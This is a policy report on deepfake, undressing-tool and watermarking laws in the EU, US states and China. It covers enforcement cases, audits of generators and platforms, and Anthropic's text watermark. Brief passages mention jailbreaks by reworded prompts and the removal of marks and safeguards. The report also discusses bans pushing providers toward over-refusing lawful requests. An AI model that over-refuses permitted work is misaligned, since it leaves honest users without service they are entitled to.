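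The regulation partly addresses these concerns by exempting medical uses and virtual fitting rooms that don't expose intimate parts, and by requiring only reasonable measures of general-purpose tools. But providers must plan for foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification, and many jailbreaks need only a cleverly worded prompt. Providers must therefore expect and correct ordinary jailbreaks, although one successful jailbreak would not by itself prove a breach. The concern about over-filtering is harder to dismiss because the ban, like China's rules, doesn't penalize providers for refusing lawful requests.

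EDRi also points out that companies in the EU can still build AI systems that the AI Act bans there and sell them elsewhere. An undressing app sold only outside the EU could therefore be lawful under the Act even if its developer worked in Berlin.

### Tennessee, Minnesota and Britain

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects people's voices as well as their images, allows lawsuits against anyone who makes available a tool whose primary purpose or function is producing a person's likeness or voice without authorisation. This would clearly cover an app that sells imitations of one famous singer, but probably not a general video model, however many fakes people made with it, because its main purpose is something else. A record company can also sue on behalf of an artist who has an exclusive contract with it.

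The law is less certain for a voice-cloning service that accepts any recording. The service's primary function is to imitate particular people, but many of its customers are cloning their own voices or have permission. The provider could strengthen its defence by making users read a sentence aloud to prove the voice is theirs. The Act doesn't require this check, but without it the provider would find it harder to argue that the tool is for authorised copies.

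xAI has so far failed to block Minnesota's outright ban on undressing tools. In December 2025 the British government announced a criminal offence of creating or supplying such tools, which could deter even operators too poor to fear a fine.

California prosecutors can act against undressing tools without a ban on them. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of several undressing websites. The Assembly committee cites that complaint's figure of more than 200 million visits to such sites in six months.

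### The lawsuits over Grok

On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Elon Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images. The suits allege that the chatbot's "spicy mode" was deliberately built to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'* (2026) reports a similar allegation.

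For other developers, the legal arguments matter more than the amounts at stake. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* that both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also claims that its trade practices law forbids offering a tool with such weak safeguards. The courts have not decided either case.

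If only the claim about misleading consumers succeeded, the easiest response for other companies would be to promise less, because a provider that advertises no safeguards can't mislead anyone about them. If Oregon's other claim succeeded, companies would need safeguards whatever they advertised. That is close to the EU's test for missing safeguards, but it is based on a consumer protection law. Both claims concern what the companies did, not what users posted, which should make Section 230 harder to use as a defence.

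Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports on a proposed class action in California. The plaintiff alleges that xAI knowingly lets Grok make such images and then uses them to train it. If that is true, filtering prompts would leave the cause in place, and a proper remedy would have to deal with the training data.

xAI has also tried to move responsibility to a user. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that in July the company sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. The user of a tool may well deserve most of the blame. But the suit can't recover much of what xAI might have to pay other plaintiffs, since few individuals have that kind of money. If xAI lost those cases, it would still have a strong financial reason to improve Grok's refusals.

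Regulators are investigating the same images under different laws. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists formal investigations by the European Commission, Ofcom (Britain's communications regulator), and the British and Irish data protection authorities.

### Why a ban leads to refusals

A provider that properly marks a fake nude has met its marking duty. Under the EU's ban, the same image could be evidence of a breach, and the mark would help identify whose tool made it. A provider with a turnover of €1 billion faces a maximum fine of €70 million under the ban, so a filter that costs €1 million is worth buying if it cuts the chance of that fine by at least about 1.4 percentage points.

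Undressing tools are also easier to regulate than political fakes. The law can depend on one question, whether the person shown consented, and a general-purpose provider can avoid even that question by refusing every request to undress someone in a photograph, with little loss to its customers. Refusing every request to depict a politician would harm honest users far more, which may be one reason legislators have not applied the same kind of ban to election deepfakes.

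The refusals that an undressing ban produces won't necessarily help block political fakes. If someone uploads a photograph, the filter only has to detect that it shows a person and that the output would be a nude. It doesn't have to recognise the person, so it can't distinguish a candidate from anyone else. But if a prompt names a celebrity, the provider needs to know who that is, and it could use the same list of names to block political fakes.

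Refusals by large companies also don't affect the small sites where much of this material is. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched about 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 of them, 46 of whom were women. Eight were shown in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on pages with their portrait or biography beside a direct link to an undressing tool, which someone refused by a large provider could follow. The study predates the ban, so it can't show whether the ban works, but it does show the kind of sites enforcement would have to reach.

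The ban covers whoever offers the tool, but it is unclear whether it covers a site that links to the tool or a person who alters an open-weight model at home. Shultz and colleagues want it to cover these gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. They also want app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to be required to check whom they serve. An undressing site that ignores an EU fine would still struggle to make money if it could not take payments.

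## One fake video under each law, made with a hosted tool and with an open-weight model

Suppose a fake video of a candidate confessing to taking bribes appears online a week before a mayoral election in the autumn of 2027, after California's duties on platforms and hosting sites have begun. Which laws the video breaks depends on where it circulates and how it was made. The cases below cover Minnesota's election law, California's AI Transparency Act, the EU's AI Act and China's rules. Chinese mayors don't face a popular vote, so the Chinese version shows a serving mayor.

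### A consultant with a hosted app

A consultant working for a rival campaign uploads a photograph and a script to company B's app, which runs on company A's model. The app marks the file correctly. The consultant posts the clip without a label, from an account that doesn't mention the campaign.

In Minnesota, the consultant has committed a crime by spreading a deepfake that they knew was false to change the election result. The campaign may be liable too, because the law also covers contracts to spread a deepfake. Companies A and B have broken no rule. The candidate can ask a court to order the consultant to take the video down, but must first find out who posted it.

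California's Act punishes nobody here, but it helps the candidate trace the clip. B's free verification tool will show which system made it, but not who used the system. To identify the user, the candidate would need to subpoena B's records, and the Act doesn't require B to keep any. Even if B has the consultant's payment card on file, a week is very little time to get that record.

If the app had left out the mark, B would owe $35,000 for the week before the election, and none of it would go to the candidate. The consultant does not violate the Act even by stripping the mark, because the Act places no duties on users. If the consultant uploads a screen recording that has lost the mark, the platform has no mark to show viewers.

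In an EU country, the consultant's firm had to label the clip, whatever its intentions. A national authority could fine a firm up to €15,000 if its turnover was €500,000. An unpaid supporter acting alone could post the same clip without labelling it. The draft guidelines were stricter. According to Conventus Law, a legal publisher, their personal-use exemption did not cover a deepfake of a local mayor shared on social media to criticise policy.

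The candidate may have a stronger case under older laws. Falsely presenting someone as a confessed criminal is defamation in many countries, so this clip is more likely than the fake withdrawal to count as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, and a platform that ignored a complaint about it would also risk liability. In the United States, Section 230 protects the platform, so the candidate could sue only the consultant.

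B faces the most legal risk in China. It had to review the script and the video, and regulators could treat the false confession as illegal content that B failed to stop. B would also have checked the consultant's identity at sign-up, so unless the consultant used somebody else's phone number, the police could find them quickly.

### The same video from a home computer

In the second case, somebody downloads an open-weight video model and an add-on that another person trained on pictures of the candidate. The add-on is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small file that changes what a model produces without altering its original parameters. The video's maker deletes the software that adds marks, generates the clip offline and posts it from a throwaway account, and nobody identifies them.

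Minnesota's offence is the same, but prosecutors have nobody to charge and the candidate has nobody to name in a request for a court order.

California's Act covers whoever produces a generative AI system that the public can use, so it doesn't cover a person who alters a model for private use. The model's developer had to mark the output, and may have done so until the video's maker deleted the marking software. The developer also can't identify a licensee to act against. The hosting site is liable only if it knew that the model didn't mark its output, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that this duty applies whether or not the site charges for downloads. The LoRA probably falls outside the duty, because the Act defines a generative AI system as one that can generate content, and a LoRA can't do that without the model it alters.

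The EU's rules come closest to reaching nobody. The developer published only a model, which carries no marking duty, and the Commission treats tools for customising a model the same way. The video's maker doesn't have to label it if they acted privately. Assembling a system for their own use probably didn't make them a provider, because a provider acts under its own name or trademark, which hardly describes an anonymous person at home. If it did, the personal-use exemption wouldn't apply, since it covers only deployers. If the maker was secretly working for a campaign, they did have to label the video, but no regulator could establish that without knowing who they were.

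In China, the maker broke the duty to declare the clip synthetic, and the platform could tell viewers only that the clip is "suspected" of being synthetic. Regulators can find only the platform, so it would pay any fine for failing to stop the clip.

| Law and tool | Who has breached what | State of mind needed | Who can act | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, hosted app | The consultant, and perhaps the campaign: spreading an election deepfake | Knowledge or recklessness, plus intent to injure the candidate or influence the result | Prosecutors; the candidate can seek a court order | 90 days in jail and $1,000, or 5 years for a repeat offence; a convicted rival candidate loses the nomination or office |
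| Minnesota, open-weight model | The unknown maker: the same offence | The same | The same people, with nobody to charge or sue | The same, but only on paper |
| California, hosted app | Nobody, if B marked the file; otherwise B | None | Attorney General, city or county lawyers | $5,000 a day |
| California, open-weight model | Perhaps the hosting site, for offering a model that doesn't mark its output | Knowledge | The same government lawyers | $5,000, possibly only once |
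| EU, hosted app | The consultant's firm: no label | None | National authority | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower for a small firm |
| EU, open-weight model | Probably nobody | – | – | None |
| China, hosted app | The consultant: spreading false information; B: failing to stop it | None | Internet regulator, police | Prosecution for the consultant; 10 million yuan and closure for B |
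| China, open-weight model | The unknown maker: no declaration; the platform, if it failed to act | None | Internet regulator, police | 10 million yuan and closure for the platform |

### Tools from abroad

The EU's marking duty covers a provider anywhere in the world if it offers its tool in the EU or people use the output there. But according to the European Commission, incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU doesn't by itself create duties for a foreign provider that hasn't offered its tool there. If the consultant disguised their location to use a hosted app meant only for customers in Brazil, the app's provider would probably have no duty to mark the video.

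Being outside the EU is less likely to exempt the person who posts the clip. A foreign firm must label a deepfake if it foresees an audience in the EU, and the Commission's examples of this include posting the deepfake on the globally accessible internet. A consultant in Belgrade who targets a Croatian election therefore has the same duty as one in Zagreb, though a Croatian authority would have much more trouble collecting a fine from the consultant in Belgrade.

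California's duty applies only if the public in the state can use the tool, so a provider can avoid it by blocking Californians. China's rules on generative AI cover services for the mainland public. Minnesota's law is the least affected by where the tool came from, because it applies to the speaker. But if the speaker is abroad, prosecutors would need another government's help.

### How often nobody can be named

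Two analyses of news reports give a rough idea of how common the home-computer case is. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI. In 9.4% of them, about 90, neither the developer nor the deployer was known. Deepfakes accounted for 80% of those cases, many of them posted anonymously on social media. This doesn't mean that 80% of deepfakes are untraceable. The database relies on news coverage, nearly all of it in English, so the figures reflect what journalists report more than how often these incidents happen.

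In one such case, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated fake nude images of their classmates. The police investigation stalled partly because officers couldn't recover any of the images, so they had no file to check for a mark.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger set of 9,001 incidents from three databases, dating from 2016 to September 2026. A language model coded which organisation, if any, had provided or deployed the system in each incident, and it agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100. Of the 3,828 incidents involving malicious use, 1,706 (45%) had no organisation named as provider or deployer.

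The 45% includes cyberattacks and scams as well as deepfakes. It is better evidence of how often the tool is unknown than of how often the culprit escaped, because the researchers counted only organisations. A fake whose maker went to prison would still be among the 1,706 if nobody knew which company's tool had produced it. Marks are meant to identify the tool in such cases.

The study's main analysis covers the 1,901 incidents that the researchers could match to companies' filings with the US securities regulator. Each involves a named company, so the analysis can't measure how often nobody is named. Companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, but in 62 of the 64 incidents involving disinformation or surveillance, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after the event. The most likely explanation is that such incidents cost the companies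 little, though the researchers saw only the filings, not the costs.

### Models altered to depict real people

Making a model that imitates a particular person takes little money or skill. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found online guides for doing this with only 20 pictures, 15 minutes and a powerful home graphics card. They also counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models, as of December 2024. These had almost 15 million downloads in total, and 80% were tagged as LoRAs.

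Among the 100 most downloaded of these models, 97 depicted women, mainly actors and musicians, and none depicted a politician. But some of the people depicted were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers, so a mayoral candidate isn't too obscure to be a target. The download counts don't show how many images people made or what they did with them.

People who couldn't train a model could pay someone else to do it on Civitai, which let users post paid requests called bounties. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 and confirmed that 323, about 7%, asked for deepfakes of real people. In such cases, the person who wants the fake and the person who alters the model don't need to know each other's names.

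Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, call verifiable examples of harm from altered models "surprisingly scarce". They suggest that a causal link is hard to prove and that news reports tend to describe the misuse without examining the model behind it. They still think it plausible that altered models produced some of the deepfakes in the news.

### Duties on people who alter models

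Williams and colleagues use "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies somebody else's model. They consider requirements that EU and UK lawmakers could place on these developers, such as registering, testing the altered model, replacing any safeguards they had weakened and reporting incidents. A regulator could then act directly against whoever made a harmful alteration, which in the confession case is whoever trained the LoRA on the candidate's face.

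However, downstream developers are numerous, from hobbyists to large companies, and most of their alterations are harmless. Small developers might leave the market or ignore the rules, and some wouldn't know they had weakened a safeguard. Williams and colleagues would therefore limit any duties to a subset of developers, perhaps those who use more than a set amount of computing power. That limit would suit dangerous alterations to the most powerful models, but it would exempt someone who trained a LoRA at home in 15 minutes.

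A test based on purpose would suit deepfakes better. Tennessee's ELVIS Act already uses one, and a LoRA trained on one candidate's face would meet it much more clearly than a general video model does. An anonymous author could still escape liability, but many authors want an audience and some collect tips, so the hosting site at least has an account to investigate. All the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted came from just 2,804 accounts, and one account uploaded 975 of them.

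### Duties on the original developer

A law could instead require the original developer to guard against later alterations. The developer might have to test how easily others can remove the model's safeguards, vet customers before they alter the model, monitor what they do and cut off those who break the terms. Williams and colleagues think some regulation of this kind will be necessary. Many of these measures are already common practice for closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service.

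They also acknowledge that many of these measures are impractical for open models. Once the weights are public, the developer has to rely on safeguards it built in before release, such as a watermark trained into the weights, and further training may undo them. If the law held developers responsible for every alteration, their safest choice would be not to publish weights. That would prevent some fakes, but it would also take the models away from small companies and researchers who use them lawfully, and leave more of the market to a few large providers.

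New duties also wouldn't affect models that people already have. When Hawkins and colleagues did their research, people were still downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022, more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site they studied. Williams and colleagues' case for upstream regulation is strongest for the most capable models, where each new release may add a new danger, but people can fake a confession without the newest model.

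Lawmakers could also rely on ordinary negligence law and clarify how it applies. This would avoid burdening thousands of harmless developers, and harm from a specialised alteration is easier to foresee than harm from a general model. But courts act only after the damage, and claimants must find a defendant who can pay.

### Duties on hosting sites

Hosting sites are easier to regulate because there are few large ones and they are easy to find. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that these sites enforce their own terms more actively, ban repeat offenders and require evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for producing child sexual abuse material, which suggests that enforcement can work. At the time, its rules on real people covered the sample pictures on the site but didn't clearly prohibit models of those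 people.

One objection is that a host may not know what a model does. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), a paper on finding models made to generate child sexual abuse material, examined 63,288 LoRAs on one large site and found that fewer than a quarter came with detailed information about their training. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to screen the files themselves, and *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) describes one that avoids producing the harmful images an ordinary test would require. The problem is milder with a LoRA of a politician, because the host can generate a test picture. But the host would still have to recognise a mayoral candidate and decide whether a model made for satire should stay.

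Users may also move elsewhere. Civitai removed its models of real people in May 2025. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of sites where people exchange fake intimate images, found that mentions of such resources on 4chan, an anonymous message board, rose sharply two months later, which it treats as possible displacement. The rise was brief, and it doesn't show how many of Civitai's former users moved there. Finding a file through an anonymous forum takes more effort than searching a well-organised website, so the removal may have stopped casual users, if not determined ones.

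The larger problem for elections is that the maker may not need an altered model. If an open-weight video model can animate a single photograph, as company B's app does, the maker can use the candidate's campaign portrait, and removing every LoRA of a real person would make no difference. Consent rules for hosting sites would therefore protect film stars, whose LoRAs thousands of people download, much better than they would protect a candidate for mayor.

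## What developers and platforms have done so far

Most large companies that generate images were marking them more than a year before the EU or California required it, but most small apps built on other companies' models were not. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators. They asked each one for a picture of a PhD student and for an obvious deepfake, Donald Trump in a McDonald's. Then they read the files' metadata, ran the publicly available watermark detectors and searched the companies' documentation for mentions of marking.

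Only 19 of the 50 marked at least some of their images.

| Type of generator | Marked at least some images |
|---|---|
| Run by the company that trained the model | 8 of 10 |
| App using another company's model through a programming interface | 6 of 15 |
| Model or demo hosted on Hugging Face | 2 of 10 |
| App that doesn't say whose model it uses | 3 of 15 |

Of 50 AI image generators examined, 19 marked their pictures with metadata or an invisible watermark. Twelve used metadata, which is easy to remove, and eight used an invisible watermark, with Google's Gemini using both. Nine of the 50 put a visible label on the picture, but five of those let users remove it by ticking a box or paying.

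Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use an open-source watermark in some of their models, but the testers couldn't find it in many of the apps that run those models. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies mark images mainly out of self-interest, since many also run a platform or search engine and gain from keeping AI images out of their feeds and training data. Small apps don't have that incentive, and their customers often want images without a mark.

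In September 2026 Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, made 17 images and videos with ten popular tools and found machine-readable marks in all but two, both from Luma, a video and image company. This looks far better than the earlier result, but the tools came mostly from large companies, and eight of the ten large generators tested in 2025 already marked their output. The kind of mark has changed more, with signed C2PA metadata in three of those ten generators in 2025 and in six of the ten tools in 2026, though the two lists overlap only partly.

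The testers could read an invisible watermark in only four of the 17 files. Other files may have had watermarks that only the company can check. The test took place more than two months before the EU's deadline for existing tools, so it can't show who missed it.

### How often platforms label marked files

In three audits, testers posted AI-made files on social media and counted how many the platforms labelled. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran the first in October 2025. It published 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

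Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues then uploaded their 17 files to four platforms in September and checked them after 24 hours. (YouTube takes only video, so it received eight.)

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
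| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | Not tested |

Instagram's improvement is too large to be due to sampling chance. The other differences are harder to interpret, because the two tests used different tools and the second was very small.

Many of the failures involved files with intact marks. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, but it labelled neither of OpenAI's two files, which both had it. X labelled files from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI and Runway but missed Adobe's. All four platforms labelled everything from Gemini, so platforms can read other companies' marks. In March, Indicator found that labelling also depended on the device used for the upload. IPTC attributes some of that month's failures to a difference in standards. Meta's generator recorded the AI origin in a metadata field that Instagram read, but LinkedIn, TikTok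 and YouTube did not recognise some of those images.

These audits posted only AI-made files, so they don't measure how often platforms wrongly label genuine files as AI-made. The risk of such mislabeling grows as platforms add classifiers that don't depend on marks. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review of 40 platforms' policies, found that 13 say they label AI content automatically, but only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, offer a way to appeal a wrong label. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026 and now lets creators remove labels based only on the classifier.

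### Deepfakes already in the feed

Platforms do worse with the posts people see. At the end of August 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from the four platforms by searching for words such as "war", "trump" and "migrants", plus five AI-related terms. Three of the researchers examined a random 500 by eye, using a codebook based on the European Commission's July guidelines, and judged 75 to be deepfakes.

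Searches using the political and social terms returned 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) had a platform label. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

The gap between 61% in the upload test and 33% here probably comes from what happens to a file before someone posts it. The testers posted files straight from the generator, while an ordinary post may be a screen recording, a copy of a copy, or the output of a tool that never marked it. Some people also remove marks on purpose. The audit can't separate these causes. It also probably undercounts deepfakes, since the researchers required clear visual signs of AI. Five posts they couldn't identify as synthetic had an AI label from the platform.

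AI labels are also easy to miss. On Instagram, 40% of the labels in the larger collection appeared only in the post's description, which takes a tap or two to open. The people who posted the content added about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok, an improvement on 2025, when audits found that they added most of them. In an audit that year, AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms, found labels on about half of the AI imagery in TikTok's search results and 23% of it on Instagram. The Instagram figure is based on only 13 posts.

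### Labelling in China

When China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Douyin and other Chinese companies introduced labels or detection tools, and Zhipu's chatbot began adding a disclaimer to text that users copied from it (Caixin Global, 2025). According to Xiong in *The Label Mandate*, ByteDance's video generator Jimeng uses a watermark meant to survive screen recording, although the measures don't require one.

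Compliance since then has been uneven. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), which reviews the first ten months, describes how providers use the exception for copies without a visible label. Jimeng gives free users a labelled video and sells the version without a visible label to paying customers. Another ByteDance service for short videos also offers copies without a visible label, but explains the legal conditions to the user. The exception therefore works partly as a paid feature, which someone planning a fake can afford.

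The review still found many obviously AI-made videos without labels on WeChat and the social network Rednote in early June 2026, after several enforcement campaigns. Digital artists also complain that Rednote and Weibo wrongly label their work as possibly AI-made, and some now livestream themselves drawing to prove it isn't.

These are one observer's impressions, and there seems to be no upload test of Chinese platforms like the Western ones. The regulator's removal figures can't substitute for one, since Rednote alone receives more than 9 million posts a day. OCPL says China has no binding standard for how much AI content a platform must detect.

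### What survives editing

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded files to platforms, downloaded them again, and found that the platforms had stripped most of the metadata marks. Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still recognise files generated by their own companies' models. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the files people download. This may be because Chinese law requires platforms to do so, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is used to complying.

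Watermarks can survive screenshots. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes how SynthID identified a fake image of Senator Mitch McConnell that spread across several platforms as screenshots in July 2026. But watermarks can still fail after ordinary handling. The EBU reports that Google's detector missed a photograph of a screen showing one of Google's own images. A Reuters test in July found that Meta's new detector missed some of Meta's images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal.

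Detection tools can also be unreliable. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini three times about a doctored photograph of a crying woman that the White House had posted. The first answer was that someone had altered it with Google's AI, the second that it was authentic, and the third that Google's AI had not made it, so a newsroom that asked only once could have published any of the three.

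Deliberate removal of marks is harder to measure, because the people who succeed don't report it. OCPL found free software and paid services on the shopping site Taobao for removing visible labels. When marks are gone, platforms rely on classifiers. OCPL cites research in which commercial detectors caught 91% of fully synthetic images but only 55% of real images that AI had partly altered. A faked confession made from genuine campaign footage would also be a partial alteration.

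### Detectors missing in August

California's law took effect on 2 August 2026 and required large providers to offer the public a free tool to check for their marks. Indicator and WITNESS looked for these tools at 13 companies above the law's original threshold of a million monthly users, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney, ElevenLabs and TikTok. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a tool that recognised all the images its own generator had made.

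The Californian duty had no grace period for existing tools, and the companies had known about it since 2024, so the EU deadline does not explain the missing detectors. At $5,000 a day, a provider without a detector would have owed about $50,000 by 12 August, when Indicator published its results. For companies of this size, that is less than the cost of one engineer for a few months. Still, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok all released public detectors in 2026, with Meta's and TikTok's arriving over the summer.

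### Anthropic's text watermark

The first widely noticed response to the new rules was Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark the text it writes. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives compliance with the EU AI Act as the reason.

A language model often has several equally good candidates for the next word, such as "overcast" or "grey" after "The weather today was cold and", and normally picks one at random. A watermarked model instead uses a secret key and the preceding few words to pick. This adds nothing to the text, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices fit the pattern, and the check is more reliable for longer passages. In code or a short factual reply, often only one word is right, so the watermark is faint or absent.

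Anthropic says it applies the watermark worldwide because it has no "durable way to scope it by region". By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also listed watermarks for older models, though for six of them the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Anyone can check a file for Claude's signed metadata, but the text detector is in private preview, open only to regulators, journalists, researchers and some businesses.

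Users objected within days, and some cancelled their subscriptions. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) sorts the complaints into four: the watermark makes the output worse, secretly identifies users, is too easy to remove to be useful, and is impossible to escape. Earlier research contradicts the last two, finding that light editing usually leaves the watermark in place but a thorough rewrite removes it.

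To test the first complaint, Nemecek and colleagues ran Google's published watermarking method, on which Anthropic's is based, on two open-weight models. In prose, the watermark affected quality no more than changing the random starting point did. In code, where programmers had objected to the watermark, one model lost three percentage points of correctness and the other showed no measurable loss. The detector did little better than chance at identifying watermarked code.

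The privacy complaint is harder to settle. Anthropic says that nothing in the watermark or its key can identify a user. But a company that gave each customer a different key could identify the source of a text by trying each key, and no outside test could distinguish this from a single shared key. Nemecek and colleagues don't accuse Anthropic of this, but they argue that only an independent audit of the keys could rule it out, and that no institution exists to do one. Fábrega and colleagues raise a similar problem with the watermarking code Google and Meta have published, since outsiders can't tell how closely it matches what the companies use.

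Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, objects that Anthropic went further than it had to. The EU's rules don't require a mark on text that a model has only corrected or translated, but Claude's translations carry one. Masnick accepts that separating such text from text the model generated would be awkward, but suspects that Anthropic could limit the watermark to Europe. Masnick's larger worry is that people will use detectors to accuse anyone who had AI help with a draft. Anthropic warns that the mark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

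### Requests for real politicians

No transparency law requires generators to refuse requests, and they do so inconsistently. In the 2025 test, only a few of the 50 generators, including some from companies that run their own models, rejected the prompt for Trump in a McDonald's.

Since 2024, AI companies have both tightened and loosened their limits on depicting public figures. Midjourney blocked prompts for Joe Biden and Donald Trump in March 2024, ahead of the US election, and OpenAI's image generator at the time refused requests for public figures by name. That August, xAI added an image generator to Grok that readily produced pictures of Trump and Kamala Harris. In March 2025, OpenAI relaxed its rule, letting ChatGPT depict adult public figures unless they opted out. Indicator summed up the new policy in a headline as "we're doing impersonation now". OpenAI said it made the change because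 it didn't want to decide who was important enough to protect. Competition from less restrictive tools may also have played a part.

OpenAI was stricter with video. Its Sora 2 app, released in autumn 2025, blocked videos of living public figures who hadn't agreed to appear but allowed videos of dead ones. Within weeks users had made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr. After King's estate complained, OpenAI stopped those videos and let other estates opt out.

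Other restrictions followed a scandal or a threat to revenue. Civitai removed its models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies, and xAI restricted Grok's editing of real people's photographs after the outcry of January 2026. None of these changes clearly resulted from a state election deepfake law, which is consistent with the fact that those laws do not cover toolmakers. Even with these policies, popular chatbots still made election deepfakes in the Brennan Center's tests before the 2026 midterms.

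Nobody seems to have tested the same tools with the same political prompts every year since 2024, so the evidence for this trend is mostly the companies' own announcements. Those don't show how a filter handles prompts about a school board candidate, or how easily a reworded prompt gets past it.

### How much of this is due to law

Anthropic's watermark is the best evidence that law changed a product. Anthropic began marking its text only once the EU required it, and says the law was the reason. Users in Texas now get watermarked text as a result. Its competitors' choices had differed from one another when they had no legal duty. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, while OpenAI built a text watermark and decided that year not to release it. Nemecek and colleagues list OpenAI's reasons, which included the number of people a detector would wrongly flag and the burden on non-native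 speakers, who rely more on AI help.

ByteDance, unlike Anthropic, marks its output differently by country. In China its free tools put a visible label on videos, as the law requires, but its overseas service Seedance 2.0 leaves the label off by default. Chinese users can reach the overseas service through a virtual private network. The two companies may differ because of what customers notice. An invisible mark costs little to apply everywhere, but a visible one drives customers away, so a company has a strong reason to use it only where the law requires.

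The law had less to do with the metadata in large companies' images, since eight of ten such generators already marked their output in early 2025. It may have led companies to strengthen those marks. OpenAI added Google's watermark to its images in May 2026, while experts were finishing the EU's Code, and the summer's new detectors came out just before or after the August deadlines. But Meta also cited the US midterms as a reason for its transparency work, so the timing alone doesn't show that the law caused these changes.

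The cause of better labelling by platforms is even harder to identify. California's duty on large platforms does not begin until January 2027 (Maxwell, 2026, *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*). The Digital Services Act's risk duties have applied to the largest platforms since 2023, but labelling was poor for most of that time. Instagram's labelling improved sharply between March and September 2026, which may be partly because the new rules were approaching, the audits had brought bad publicity, or engineers had fixed a fault.

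Law should make the most difference to small apps, which had the least reason to mark their output without it. In the 2025 test, only 11 of the 40 generators outside the large-company group marked theirs. No one seems to have published a new audit of these generators since the rules took effect. Enforcement will be difficult even where the duty is clear, because only 3 of the 40 apps and websites whose home country the testers checked were based in the EU.
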